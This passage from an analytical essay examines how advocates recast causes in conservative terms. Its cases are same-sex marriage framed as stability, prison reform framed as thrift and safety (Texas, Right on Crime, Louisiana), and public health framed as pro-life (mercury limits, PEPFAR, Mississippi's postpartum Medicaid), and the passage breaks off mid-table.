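Some writers on the left took no comfort in Blankenhorn's conversion. The Nation's *What's Still the Matter With David Blankenhorn* describes his views on marriage, both before and after the conversion, as "regressive" and "punitive". Two years earlier, Kronzak (2010) complained in *Ted Olson, Keep Your Hands Off My Body* that Olson's article made gay marriage a "family value" in the worst sense.

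Some supporters of gay rights objected to this argument from the start. Paula Ettelbrick, a lawyer at the gay rights organization Lambda Legal, questioned in a 1989 essay whether marriage was a path to liberation. As a feminist, she distrusted an institution that had long subordinated wives to husbands. She also expected that once some gay people could marry, those who didn't would lose sympathy and legal protection, and she wanted the law to recognize many kinds of family. Michael Warner, a literary scholar, argued in *The Trouble with Normal* (1999) that marriage gives some couples legitimacy at the expense of everyone who lives differently.

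This objection raises the third of the four questions again, and the conservative texts support it. Sullivan complained that an elderly woman and her nurse might qualify for domestic partnership. Ettelbrick could have replied that they, too, may need health insurance and a secure home. Rauch wanted marriage to be "expected of everybody", so people who never marry would be failing to do what is expected of them.

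Sullivan answered the objection in his essay. He wrote that much of the gay leadership saw marriage as absorption into straight society, but he guessed that most gay people now felt "a desire to belong" more than a need to rebel. He also defended ranking married couples above others, arguing that society gives them advantages because they take on obligations, and that it can do so without despising anyone else. When the interviewer asked Rauch whether marriage had any downside for gay people, he said he saw none. Sullivan's reply is persuasive about what most gay couples wanted, and more than 800,000 marriages support it, but neither he nor Rauch offered unmarried people much beyond encouragement to marry.

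### From rights to commitment

American campaigns were slower than Sullivan to talk about commitment. Their earlier ads often listed what couples lacked, such as hospital visits, inheritance and tax benefits, and called the ban discrimination. By May 2012, when Oppenheimer interviewed Blankenhorn, same-sex marriage had lost everywhere it had been put to a referendum.

The defeat in California in 2008 led advocates to study voters who were undecided or uneasy. Freedom to Marry, a national campaign group, and Third Way, a center-left think tank, did some of the research. Most of these voters told researchers that people like them marry for love and commitment, but many said gay couples wanted to marry for rights and benefits, or had no idea why they did. The advertisements about benefits had apparently confirmed a suspicion that gay couples wanted something other than marriage as these voters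 understood it.

Campaigns then changed their message. Their new advertisements showed couples who had been together for decades, often with parents or ministers speaking about them, and stressed the commitment the couples wanted to make. In November 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and Minnesotans rejected a constitutional ban.

This message resembles the conservative case but makes a different linking claim. Sullivan argued that marriage would make gay couples more settled, while the campaigns presented couples who were already settled and asked voters to recognize one of their own values in them. The campaigns' claim is easier to believe because viewers can judge the couple on the screen and don't have to predict what marriage will do. It also avoids suggesting that gay couples need taming.

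The research came from groups that wanted to win, and it consisted largely of polls and focus groups, which can show how voters think but not how many votes an advertisement changed. The 2012 victories may also have had other causes. President Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage that May, support had been rising nationally for years, and all four states voted for him.

### Republican opinion since the peak

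Gallup has asked Americans about same-sex marriage since 1996, when 27 percent favored legal recognition. Republican support reached 40 percent in 2016, according to Florida Politics (2025), and peaked at 55 percent in 2021 and 2022, the only two years with majority support among Republicans. It fell to 49 percent in 2023, according to Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*. Gallup published later readings in *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

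| Republicans who say | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 55% | 41% | 37% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 56% | 38% | 35% |

Among all adults, support fell only from 71 to 65 percent over the same four years, and Democrats did not move at all.

The 2026 survey reached 1,001 adults. If about 300 of them were Republicans, the 95 percent confidence interval around 37 percent extends at least five points each way. The drop from 41 to 37 percent could therefore be chance, but the drop from 55 percent is far too large to be explained that way.

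The second row of the table helps show whether the stability argument persuaded Republicans. A conservative can accept that argument and prefer that gay couples marry while still thinking their relationships wrong. If many Republicans had supported same-sex marriage for that reason, their support could have held up while their moral approval fell. Instead, the two figures fell together and stayed within three points of each other. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that most Republican support depended on a general attitude toward gay people, and that few Republicans supported same-sex marriage because of the conservative case.

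The timing also fits a political explanation. Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, told Axios that the 2024 campaign "could have been part of this". The change also extended beyond marriage. Over the past five years, the share of Republicans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22 to 5 percent. Gallup connects the change with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programs.

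This evidence cannot show whether Sullivan's argument contributed to the rise in support or to the fall, since it was in print throughout both. During the rise, courts and legislatures were also changing the law, and more Americans came to know openly gay people. Growing support may itself have persuaded others. According to an essay published by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, support nearly doubled in ten years among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, so people were changing their minds. The essay suggests that many did so because a majority already had.

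Experiments make that comparison on a small scale. Feinberg and Willer tested an appeal to patriotism, and Jansson and Strimling tested an argument based on the binding values that was close to Sullivan's. But these experiments end too soon to show how years of party politics affect readers. Although Gallup's polls cover those years, each uses a new sample, and the people who call themselves Republicans also change. The polls therefore cannot show whether the Republicans who stopped supporting same-sex marriage had ever found the argument about stable families convincing.

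## Prison reform argued as saving public money

The record of conservatives is clearer on prisons than on same-sex marriage, because Republican legislators in several states voted to hold fewer prisoners after their party had campaigned for decades on longer sentences. One of the first was Jerry Madden of Texas. In 2005 Tom Craddick, the Republican speaker of the state House, put him in charge of the committee that oversees prisons. Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012) gives Craddick's instructions as Madden remembered them: "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much."

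### Texas in 2007

Madden knew little about prisons and teamed up with John Whitmire, a Democrat who chaired the matching Senate committee. They concluded that too many people were failing probation and too many released prisoners were committing new crimes, which kept refilling the prisons. In 2005 they passed a bill to shorten probation terms so that officers could supervise fewer people more closely. Governor Rick Perry vetoed it after prosecutors objected, as the political scientists Dagan and Teles recount in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (2015).

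By January 2007 Texas held about 153,000 prisoners, and the legislature's budget analysts predicted that the state would need 17,000 more beds by 2012, at a cost of at least $2 billion. For the next two years, the prison department asked for $523 million to build and run new prisons and $184 million to rent space in county jails. Legislators instead added $241 million for treatment and alternatives to prison, according to CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009), and this time Perry signed the legislation. The money was for 4,500 beds and 5,200 places in treatment programs. Some of the beds were in short-term lockups, where people who broke the rules of probation or parole could spend about 60 days instead of going to prison.

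The CSG Justice Center, which advises state governments and had helped design the plan, put the net savings at $443.9 million over two years, the difference between what the department asked for and what it got. Spending did not fall. The department needed $5.19 billion to carry on as before, and *Mid Legislative Session Report* (Fabelo, 2007) shows that the House and Senate bills each gave it about $5.5 billion or more.

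More than half of the savings also depended on the new programs working and Texas building no more prisons. *Justice Reinvestment State Brief* counts $210.5 million saved in the two-year budget and another $233 million that the state would save only if both conditions held. Legislators had kept the option to build. The blog Grits for Breakfast (2007) listed three new prisons, with 3,990 beds, among the projects they authorized in the same session.

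The prison population grew by 529 in 2007 and 2008, instead of the 5,141 analysts had predicted. The new programs cannot explain all the difference, because many had not opened. By January 2009 only 309 of the 1,400 new lockup beds were in use. Meanwhile, the parole board had raised its approval rate from 26 to 31 percent, and the number of parolees sent back to prison had fallen by a quarter. The CSG Justice Center argues that the added treatment made the board more willing to release people. That is plausible, but the board's guidelines had already called for a higher rate.

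Some of the delay came from communities that would have to host the facilities while the savings went to the state budget. Amarillo opposed a treatment center in a light-industrial zone, El Paso's leaders blocked the expansion of a halfway house, and the probation department in Austin gave up on a counseling center after residents objected.

The longer record looks better. In a later summary with the same title, CSG Justice Center reports that Texas has closed 16 prison facilities and holds 34,000 fewer people than in 2007, and that these and other reforms saved or averted more than $1.6 billion. The averted costs are harder to verify than the closures because they depend on how many prisons Texas would otherwise have built.

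### What one fewer prisoner saves

Advocates often wrongly estimate a reform's savings by multiplying the number of people it keeps out of prison by the average cost of a prisoner. In Texas in 2007, for example, a two-year budget of $5.19 billion and 152,889 prisoners came to about $17,000 per prisoner per year, which is slightly too high because the budget also paid for parole and probation. If a reform reduced the number of prisoners by 1,000, an advocate might claim savings of $17 million a year.

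Now suppose that the 1,000 people come from 100 prisons, ten from each. No prison can close, and a warden can't cut a shift of guards because there are ten fewer prisoners. Employee wages and benefits make up about two-thirds of state prison spending, as a contributor to the Federalist Society's *Two Views on Criminal Justice Reform* points out. The state saves on food, clothing and some medical care, say $4,000 a person, or $4 million in total. If it also spends $5,000 a person on treatment and supervision, the reform costs $1 million more than it saves. Using the average cost, the advocate would have reported a gain of $12 million.

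The average cost is a better guide to savings when the state can stop paying for whole beds. Levin (2011), an analyst at the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, described a budget in which $15 million would rent about 500 beds for two years, or $15,000 per bed per year. Avoiding construction saves even more. The Senate's three prisons would have cost $233.4 million in bonds, or about $58,500 per bed before staffing.

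| What happens to the 1,000 beds | Approximate savings |
|---|---|
| They stay empty, scattered over 100 prisons | $4 million a year |
| The state stops renting them | $15 million a year |
| The state doesn't have to build them | $58 million once, plus the cost of running them |

Texas in 2007 belonged in the last row because its prisons were full and its analysts expected growth. A state with a stable prison population belongs in the first row until it closes something. The fiscal argument is therefore much stronger for stopping growth than for reducing the number of prisoners. An advocate who wants to use it should first ask which prison will close.

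### How conservatives came to own the idea

Texas had a budget surplus when it passed the 2007 plan, so a shortage of money cannot explain why its Republicans changed their minds. Dagan and Teles, in *Prison Break* (2016), treat fiscal pressure as only a small part of the explanation. Republicans had paid for prisons for decades without complaint because they thought prisons achieved enough to justify the cost.

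Several things made Republicans willing to question prison spending. Crime had fallen since the early 1990s, and after the September 11 attacks voters worried more about terrorism. Democrats had passed harsh laws of their own, which made crime a less useful issue in elections. Republicans now ran most southern states and had to pay for the prisons there. Younger Republican politicians distrusted government in general and saw no reason to exempt prisons. No powerful group within the party stood to lose from reform. Prosecutors and prison guards objected, but they had far less influence than gun owners or Christian conservatives.

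These changes gave reformers an opening, but conservatives still had to hear the argument from people they trusted. Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, went to prison over the Watergate scandal and came out an evangelical Christian. In 1976 he founded Prison Fellowship, a ministry to prisoners. His conservative views on abortion and gay rights made him hard to dismiss as a liberal. Pat Nolan, a Republican leader in the California Assembly, had pushed for more prisons before he served 25 months on a corruption charge. He then ran Prison Fellowship's policy work and recruited friends from his years in conservative politics.

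Grover Norquist, an anti-tax campaigner, had urged conservatives in 1993 to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue. He became the best-known fiscal conservative in the prison reform movement, but he did not join mainly to save money. He told Dagan and Teles that he listened because the ideas came from people he respected, and that prison savings were "pennies" next to the cost of entitlement programs, though a huge lever for a state legislator.

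The evidence that prisons often failed to reform people was decades old, but conservative politicians took it seriously only after leaders with unquestioned conservative credentials assured them that a conservative could do so. Dagan and Teles call this process identity vouching in *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015).

The recruiters also chose their issues in a deliberate order. They began with prisoners' religious freedom and then took up prison rape, and Congress unanimously passed a law on the latter in 2003. Evangelicals could care about both issues because of values they already held. Nolan moved on to help for released prisoners only after those successes, and later to sentencing, where conservatives were more divided.

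Liberals quietly helped the conservative reformers. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, hired a conservative pollster to test messages and paid for some of Nolan's and Levin's advocacy. An official at the liberal Public Welfare Foundation, which funded both men's organizations, told Dagan and Teles, "They use different words, which is what we want them to do." Dagan, quoted in New America's *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (2015), said both sides kept the cooperation discreet to protect the activists' credibility.

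The conservatives then claimed the cause as their own. Right on Crime's *Case for Reform* complains that conservatives had "ceded the intellectual ground" on criminal justice to liberals, whose ideas it says were often misguided. A piece in The Washington Times (2016) credits the movement's successes to "conservative victories" in Republican states. Liberal activists who had worked on the issue through the 1980s and 1990s might reasonably have resented this, but Dagan and Teles think other conservatives would join only if conservatives got the credit.

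### Right on Crime and its five reasons

The Texas Public Policy Foundation launched the Right on Crime campaign in 2010. More than 90 conservatives have signed its *Statement of Principles*, including Newt Gingrich, Jeb Bush and Perry, the governor who had vetoed the first Texas bill. The signers write that conservatives are known for being tough on crime and "must also be tough on criminal justice spending". They want the public to judge prisons by results, as conservatives already judge schools.

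The New Republic's *Freedom Won't Come for Free* criticizes the statement for being full of "cost", "taxpayers" and "spending" while never using "fairness", "equality" or "rights". The word count is accurate, although the signers do mention every person's "right to property and life", which they expect the justice system to protect. Besides cost, they appeal to limited government, the reform of offenders, the interests of victims, and public safety. Perry combined two of these reasons in 2015 when he said that a "big, expensive prison system" without hope of redemption was not conservative policy (quoted in Princeton SPIA, 2025). Separating the reasons is useful because they appeal to different conservatives and support different reforms.

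| Reason | Does the audience hold the value? | Is the linking claim true? | How much does the value justify? | Can opponents claim it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes, though conservatives long exempted prisons | If the state closes prisons, stops renting beds or avoids building | Any cheaper punishment, including worse food | Yes, because treatment costs money too |
| Limited government | Yes, libertarians most of all | Yes, since prisons are a use of state power | Fewer criminal laws and prisoners, but also less public treatment | Yes, because even a small government must protect life and property |
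| Redemption | Mainly religious conservatives | For some prisoners, and it is hard to tell which | Help for violent prisoners too, but not always shorter sentences | Yes, because a prisoner can repent and still serve his term |
| Victims | Yes | Where offenders work and repay what they took | Restitution for theft, little for drug offenses | Yes, because many victims want long sentences |
| Public safety | Yes, almost everyone | Depends on who gets out and how officers supervise them | Release for low-risk prisoners, longer terms for dangerous ones | Yes, whenever crime rises |

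The appeal to redemption applies to the most prisoners, since Colson's faith gave him no reason to help burglars but not murderers. It is also the least useful for shortening sentences, because a prisoner can find God without being released. The appeal to victims is the riskiest, because the signers want judges to give priority to the victim's idea of justice, and a victim may want a much longer sentence.

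Levin's version of the safety argument is more careful. Prison Legal News' *Conservatives Try to Co-opt Criminal Justice Reform* quotes him as saying that a state that already imprisons many people reaches "diminishing returns" because it begins to lock up people who were never much of a danger. If so, it can release some of them without making anyone less safe. The argument doesn't support leniency for dangerous people, and it works only if officials can tell the two groups apart.

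### What happens when researchers test the reasons

Gottlieb (2017), in *The effect of message frames on public attitudes toward criminal justice reform*, randomly assigned people to read one of six messages or none. He then asked them whether the state should stop imprisoning people for nonviolent drug offenses, property offenses of up to $1,500, and breaking parole rules. About 3,100 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to UIC Today's *Selfish motives, not fairness, the best message for criminal justice advocacy groups*.

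| Message | More support than with no message? |
|---|---|
| Prisons cost a great deal | Yes |
| Many released prisoners commit new crimes | Yes |
| Harsher sentences caused the growth in imprisonment | Yes |
| Imprisonment falls unequally on racial groups | No |
| Imprisonment harms prisoners' children | No |
| Many prisoners have mental illness or addictions | No |

The UIC Today headline overstates the result, because the message about harsher sentences appealed to fairness and worked. Gottlieb concludes that people respond more to unfairness in the punishment itself than to unfairness in who receives it. Other experiments have also found that racial equity arguments usually do little to change Americans' views on policy, though longer messages can persuade some people.

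The cost message supports Right on Crime's choice of words but provides little evidence about whether moral reframing works. Gottlieb treats cost as an appeal to self-interest, and liberal and conservative taxpayers share an interest in lower spending. His main comparisons pool all respondents, so they don't show whether the message worked better on conservatives. According to Pacific Standard's *To Mobilize Criminal Justice Reform, Appeal to the Public's Self-Interest*, Republicans and religious people supported reform less than others did.

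Of the six messages, the one about new crimes is closest to a safety argument, and it can support either side. Someone who learns that most released prisoners offend again may conclude that prison doesn't work, or that prisoners should stay there. Gottlieb's respondents leaned toward the first conclusion, but they were asked about nonviolent offenses and hadn't heard an opponent describe a murder by a parolee.

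### The case against thrift, and the reply

Marie Gottschalk, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the fullest case against the fiscal argument in Cato Unbound's *Wrong on Crime* (2016). Her case rests partly on the fact that most prison costs are fixed. A state can save substantial money only by closing prisons and laying off staff, she wrote, and unions and prison towns fight both. New York, New Jersey and California had cut their prison populations sizably without yet seeing major savings. She expected that releasing many more people would cost money for years, because they need housing, health care and help finding work.

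Gottschalk also argued that legislators can cut prison spending without releasing anyone. After the 2008 recession, many states cut programs, health services and even meals for prisoners, while the number of prisoners hardly changed. The wish to save public money can also block alternatives to prison. Several conservatives who backed Right on Crime also urged states to refuse federal money to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people, which could have paid for addiction and mental health treatment outside prison. By her figures, Texas would lose $10 billion a year by refusing.

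The law professor Hadar Aviram is more ambivalent about the same politics in her book *Cheap on Crime* (2015). She credits arguments about cost with making reform possible after the financial crisis, but warns that they encourage officials to see prisoners as a burden on the budget. The same arguments could support a county charging people for their own time in jail, since that also saves taxpayers money.

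Both critics worry about who gets left out. One of them, writing in *Two Views on Criminal Justice Reform*, notes that only 15 percent of state prisoners are there for drug offenses, while 54 percent are there for violence. Releasing every drug prisoner would leave 85 percent of state prisoners inside. Reformers who always specify "nonviolent" may also teach the public that everyone else belongs in prison. The general worry that reasons borrowed from the other side narrow a cause fits prison reform unusually well.

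Teles replied in *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (Cato Unbound, 2016) that Democrats then had full control of eight states and the District of Columbia, which together held 343,722 prisoners. The other states held 1.71 million. Emptying every prison and jail in the Democratic states would have reduced the total by only about a sixth. He saw no sign of a left-wing movement strong enough to change the law in Oklahoma or Alabama, so reform there needed Republicans, and he thought they needed their own reasons to support it. He and Dagan had also noticed that Texas and Georgia kept passing reforms after their first, as legislators found that doing so did not hurt them politically.

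Teles is right about the votes, but Gottschalk's objection about scope still holds unless reforms for nonviolent offenders lead to broader ones. Teles could show only that some states had continued reforming, and his reply also assumes that states would not reverse their reforms.

### From the First Step Act to Louisiana's reversal

South Carolina followed Texas with a reform law in 2010, as did North Carolina and Louisiana in 2011, Georgia in 2012 and 2013, and Mississippi in 2014. Republicans controlled both legislative chambers in all of these states. Mississippi's leaders expected their law to save at least $266 million over ten years.

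Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, in which he called himself the "Law and Order candidate", seemed likely to end conservative support for prison reform. Teles predicted that federal sentencing reform would become harder, but that states would probably keep the reforms they had passed, since Republicans were unlikely to "turn their backs on their handiwork". Both predictions were partly wrong.

In December 2018 Trump signed the First Step Act, which shortened some mandatory federal sentences and let many prisoners earn an earlier move out of prison by taking part in programs. Trump praised the bill because it would "make our communities safer" and give former inmates a second chance, and he did not rely on savings to make his case. The law was a political surprise, but its effect on the number of prisoners was limited because about 90 percent of American prisoners are in state prisons.

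In 2017, when Louisiana had the highest imprisonment rate in the country, its Republican legislature passed ten bills that shortened sentences, mostly for nonviolent offenses, and widened access to parole. Governor John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, signed them. Supporters expected to save $262 million over ten years and to spend most of it on programs to reduce crime. But in 2024 his Republican successor, Jeff Landry, called a special session on crime, and the legislature abolished parole for almost everyone who commits a crime after August 1 of that year. It also required new prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences.

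The promised savings did not protect the reforms. One reason may be that murders had risen across the country after 2020, in states with and without reforms, and voters who fear crime will pay for prisons. Safety and Justice Challenge describes the same reaction in cities and counties during the 2022 and 2024 elections, when opponents blamed reform for crime whether or not crime had risen. Another reason may be that, although Republicans had voted for the 2017 laws, a Democratic governor had made them a signature achievement and Landry had criticized them as attorney general. If Dagan and Teles are right about how conservatives adopt a position, this made the laws easier to repeal, since a conservative could do so without repudiating his own side.

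Right on Crime is still active and puts safety first in its message. Right on Crime's *A Conservative Blueprint for Public Safety* still calls the $80 billion the country spends on incarceration each year a poor return on investment, but now because the money buys too little safety. Conservatives can make this argument when crime is rising, as long as the reforms seem to work.

Federal policy has gone in two directions in Trump's second term. In June 2025 the Bureau of Prisons told its staff to move more eligible prisoners to home confinement, partly under the First Step Act. In August Trump ordered his administration to press states and cities to end cashless bail, under which people go home before trial without paying. Teles had raised the possibility of such a split in 2016, writing that conservatives might accept changes to sentencing and the treatment of released prisoners while resisting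 any change to policing. The First Step Act and Louisiana's limits on parole were both still law in 2026.

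## Public health argued as pro-life

Advocates of pollution limits, HIV treatment and health coverage have all argued that their causes are also pro-life. Unlike prison reformers, who could appeal to thrift without anyone's approval, they have had to contend with organizations that promote opposition to abortion, such as the Family Research Council and National Right to Life, some of which score members of Congress on their votes. These organizations have accepted some of the arguments and fought others.

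### From abortion to other threats to life

In American politics, "pro-life" means believing that human life deserves protection from conception onward and that abortion is therefore wrong. Advocates extend this value to other causes by agreeing that we should protect life and arguing that something else also threatens it. C. Everett Koop, an opponent of abortion who became Reagan's surgeon general, was a pro-life advocate of public health.

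Cardinal Joseph Bernardin of Chicago made one of the broadest versions of this argument in 1983. He said that people who defend the right to life of the weakest must be "equally visible in support of the quality of life" of the powerless, and applied this to taxes, welfare and health care. A writer in U.S. Catholic had understood a consistent pro-life ethic to mean opposing all direct killing, including abortion, war, euthanasia and the death penalty, and called Bernardin's extension of it "a huge jump". Someone who opposes a killing can demand that it stop, but poverty and disease have no single culprit, and people who want to end them disagree about how.

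Most Republicans do not go even as far as the writer did. *Unpacking Americans' Opinions on 'Pro-Life' Policies*, by the polling organization PRRI, found that 59 percent of Republicans want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, but only 18 percent say the same of capital punishment and 49 percent of assisted suicide. So when a listener calls himself pro-life, an advocate learns his view of abortion but little about his views on other issues.

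### Mercury and the unborn

Coal-fired power plants release mercury, which settles in water and builds up in fish. When a pregnant woman eats the fish, some of the mercury reaches the fetus and can damage its developing brain. In March 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on these emissions, and the Evangelical Environmental Network, a Christian group that campaigns on pollution and climate, set out to win Republican support for them.

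That September the group ran radio ads in the districts of three senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals* quotes the speaker, an evangelical author named Tracey Bianchi, calling every life "a precious gift from God" and urging legislators who "claim that they are pro-life" to defend it. By saying "claim", she made their position on mercury a test of their sincerity. A $250,000 campaign aimed at conservative senators followed in eight states that December. According to The World (2013), the same woman read nearly the same script in several states, with the local senator's name inserted.

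Mitch Hescox, the group's president, also testified before a House subcommittee. Sojourners' *Pro-Life = All Life* reports that he quoted a speech by John Boehner, then the Republican speaker, to the March for Life, the annual anti-abortion rally. Hescox added that protecting life includes "providing the opportunity for abundant life".

His medical claims were partly sound, since mercury does harm fetal development. But Mongabay's *Media campaign says mercury pollution a pro-life issue* (2011) also quotes him as saying that one American baby in six is born with harmful levels of mercury in its blood, and that no level is known to be safe for the unborn. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows a safe level, nobody can say which babies are above it. A figure like one in six usually counts people over a precautionary limit, which regulators set well below the level where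 they have seen harm. A skeptical senator could also ask how much of the mercury in American fish comes from American power plants.

The sharpest replies came from other opponents of abortion. Leaders connected to the Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group that opposes much environmental regulation, called the campaign "disingenuous and dangerous". Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention and others joined them in a statement that Christianity Today quotes: "The life in pro-life denotes not quality of life but life itself." They defined "pro-life" as opposition to a procedure that "intentionally results in dead babies".

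This statement contains two arguments. One is that mercury mostly impairs children rather than killing them, which fits Hescox's own list of harms in Patheos' *Pro-Life, Ensuring the Quality of Life*, including lowered IQ and weaker language skills. The other is that polluters don't intend the harm. If one thinks abortion is killing, both are good reasons to think it is worse than mercury pollution, but they aren't reasons to leave the pollution alone. The signers were defending the meaning of "pro-life," and they had a practical reason to. Crosswalk's *Is the Campaign for New Mercury Regulations Really Pro-Life?* argues that evangelicals are overwhelmingly pro-life, so any agenda that can be given that label will appeal to their emotions. A politician who supports abortion rights could then point to his votes on pollution and call himself partly pro-life.

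But other opponents of abortion disagreed with these critics. The National Association of Evangelicals backed the campaign, and the Catholic bishops, who oppose abortion as firmly as the Family Research Council does, supported the limits. In the USCCB's *Bishops Welcome New Mercury and Air Toxics Standards to Protect Human Life* (2011), Bishop Stephen Blaire said that children "inside and outside the womb" are especially vulnerable to pollution. The critics could not stop others from making a pro-life case for the rule, but they gave pro-life members of Congress a respectable reason to vote against it.

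Nobody seems to have measured whether the campaign changed any minds. Hescox later said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Could making climate change a 'pro-life' issue bring conservatives on board?* that 97 to 98 percent of people "get it" when his group speaks in pro-life terms, but this is an advocate's impression of his own audiences. The group kept using the argument to oppose later efforts to weaken the mercury rule and to campaign against methane. In 2024, Inside Climate News' *'Womb to Tomb'* still described the group as part of a minority of Christian groups trying to widen the meaning of "pro-life".

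### PEPFAR, from pro-life success to disputed vote

President George W. Bush created PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, in 2003 to fight HIV in poor countries. The program reports that it has saved 25 million lives. *PEPFAR Reauthorization* (2023), from the health policy research organization KFF, also credits it with large reductions in deaths of mothers and children. By then, Congress had renewed it three times with support from both parties.

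The pro-life case for PEPFAR is more direct than the one against mercury. People with untreated HIV usually die of it, PEPFAR pays for treatment, and mothers on treatment rarely pass the virus to their babies. Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey, one of the most active opponents of abortion in Congress, accepted this case and was the prime sponsor of the program's 2018 renewal. Devex's *US lawmaker joins anti-abortion chorus of PEPFAR opponents* reports that many people expected him to co-sponsor the next renewal.

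Instead, Smith wrote to his colleagues in June 2023 that the Biden administration had hijacked the program. He still said that it had saved millions of lives. His evidence, in the letter that C-Fam, an anti-abortion group, has posted, was as follows:

- The administration's 2022 plan for PEPFAR used the word "integrating", which Smith took to mean joining HIV work to the promotion of abortion.
- Its 2023 guidance told country programs to work with groups seeking to change laws on women's "sexual, reproductive, and economic rights". Smith read this as a reference to abortion.
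- Large grants had gone to groups that he said promote abortion. He named Population Services International, which had received $96.5 million in two years, and Pathfinder International, which had received about $5 million.

According to The Washington Times (2023), Pathfinder denied using PEPFAR money to promote abortion and said the money paid for HIV services. American law already barred foreign aid from paying for abortions or for lobbying about them. National Catholic Register's *US Pro-Lifers Fight to Explicitly Exclude Abortion-Related Groups From Global AIDS-Relief Program* explains that Smith and his allies wanted to go further and deny American money to any organization that provides or promotes abortion, even with other funds. This was the Mexico City policy, which Reagan introduced, Trump extended and Biden revoked.

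The two sides were partly answering different questions. Pathfinder may have spent every PEPFAR dollar on HIV, and Smith may still have been right that the grants supported an organization he thought was doing grave harm. Whether that should block the money depends on what it means to be pro-life. Someone who wants to save the most lives would renew the program, since it has kept millions of people alive and nobody had shown that its money caused abortions on anything like that scale. But a person who thinks being pro-life means above all avoiding any part in killing could refuse even a small indirect contribution.

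Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America, Heritage Action and the Family Research Council said they would count a vote for a five-year renewal of PEPFAR against any member of Congress who cast one. The Family Research Council's Travis Weber told Christianity Today that the program was a "massive slush fund for abortion and LGBT advocacy". In a September letter, Americans United for Life (2023) and other groups accused the administration of undermining "the value of human life in the guise of saving it". They asked Congress to protect the program and keep its money on HIV.

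Abortion opponents who worked on HIV overseas said that the accusation was wrong and that the campaign surprised them. The Daily Signal's *Christian, Pro-Life Groups Push to Reauthorize Biden's 'Reimagined' AIDS Program Promoting Abortion* reports that 350 African churches told Congress the claim was "strange, unfounded, and unfortunate". The critics also cited African views, asking Congress in a September letter to respect "the conscientious beliefs of our African partners".

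On September 28, 2023, the House passed a one-year renewal that restored the Mexico City policy. Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America (2023) celebrated, calling PEPFAR "a wonderful bipartisan program". Other critics had concerns about the program besides abortion. C-Fam's *Pro-Lifers Ask Congress to Block Abortion/Transgenderism in HIV/AIDS Bill* describes a Heritage Foundation report by Tim Meisburger, who called the program bloated and questioned spending so much on HIV drugs when diseases unrelated to "risky sexual behavior" kill more people in poor countries.

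Congress eventually agreed on a short extension, which ran out in March 2025. By then President Trump had restored the Mexico City policy, as the critics had asked, but he had also frozen foreign aid, which disrupted HIV clinics. Congress still did not renew the program, so abortion was evidently not the only obstacle. PEPFAR has continued because most of the law behind it has no end date and Congress funds it separately. The State Department has been negotiating agreements for recipient countries to take over more of the cost.

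### Medicaid for new mothers in Mississippi

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in a case about a Mississippi abortion law. More than two-thirds of the state's babies are born to people on Medicaid, which at the time covered mothers there for two months after birth. A bill to extend coverage to twelve months had been before the legislature, and Governor Tate Reeves, a Republican, had taken no position for a year. In February 2023 he still said he "needed more data", according to Our Tupelo's *Reeves signs extended Medicaid coverage for new mothers into law*.

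Two weeks later, Governor Tate Reeves endorsed the bill. In a statement quoted in the Jackson Advocate, he said he expected more mothers to be under stress after the ruling and that conservatives might have to do things that made them "philosophically uncomfortable" as part of a "new pro-life agenda". When he signed the bill on March 16, he said the true objective was "building a culture of life" and had never been winning a court case, according to a press release from his office.

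Reeves's argument started from the abortion ban his side had just put in place. Under the ban, more women will give birth, many of them poor, and some will fall ill more than two months after the birth. A legislator who voted for the ban shares responsibility for their situation, so he has a reason to pay for their care that he wouldn't have for other poor people. The argument also depends on the claim that a year of coverage protects mothers and babies. That is plausible, although insurance helps only mothers who can find a doctor.

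It is less clear that this argument got the bill passed. The state Senate had approved the bill 41 to 11 before Reeves endorsed it, according to the Magnolia Tribune. The American Medical Association's *This pediatrician speaks up for Mississippi moms, infants* describes how doctors had lobbied for the change for years. A federal rule that had kept people enrolled during the pandemic was also about to expire, so without the bill some mothers would soon have lost coverage. The pro-life reason may have mattered most to Reeves, who needed to explain why he now supported something he had resisted.

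The pro-life argument did not persuade everyone who shared the value. Philip Gunn, the Republican speaker of the state House, set up a Speaker's Commission on Life after the ruling, yet he opposed the bill when Reeves endorsed it. The argument also did not make Republican voters friendlier to Medicaid in general. A later survey in Tallahatchie News' *Poll* found that 81 percent of Mississippi's Republican primary voters opposed "Obamacare's Medicaid expansion", which would cover other poor adults. Opposition rose above 90 percent once they heard arguments against it. The wording encouraged opposition, but few of these voters seem to have thought that a pro-life state must insure everyone who is poor.

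Other Republican states made the same change, and PBS's *Medicaid coverage for new moms gains support in GOP-controlled states* describes their leaders presenting it as central to their anti-abortion agenda. Iowa's version shows that appealing to pro-life values may achieve little. Stubbs (2026), in *Reconciling Iowa's Contradictory Interest in Life*, explains that the state extended coverage from 60 days to twelve months but lowered the income limit in the same bill. About 1,700 pregnant and postpartum women and children a month lost their eligibility. Legislators could say they had given mothers a full year of care, but this was true only of mothers who still qualified.

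### Why the Medicaid argument was easier

| | Mercury limits | PEPFAR | A year of Medicaid for mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the audience hold the value? | Yes, but many apply it only to abortion | Yes, and Smith had applied it to HIV himself | Yes, and legislators had just acted on it |
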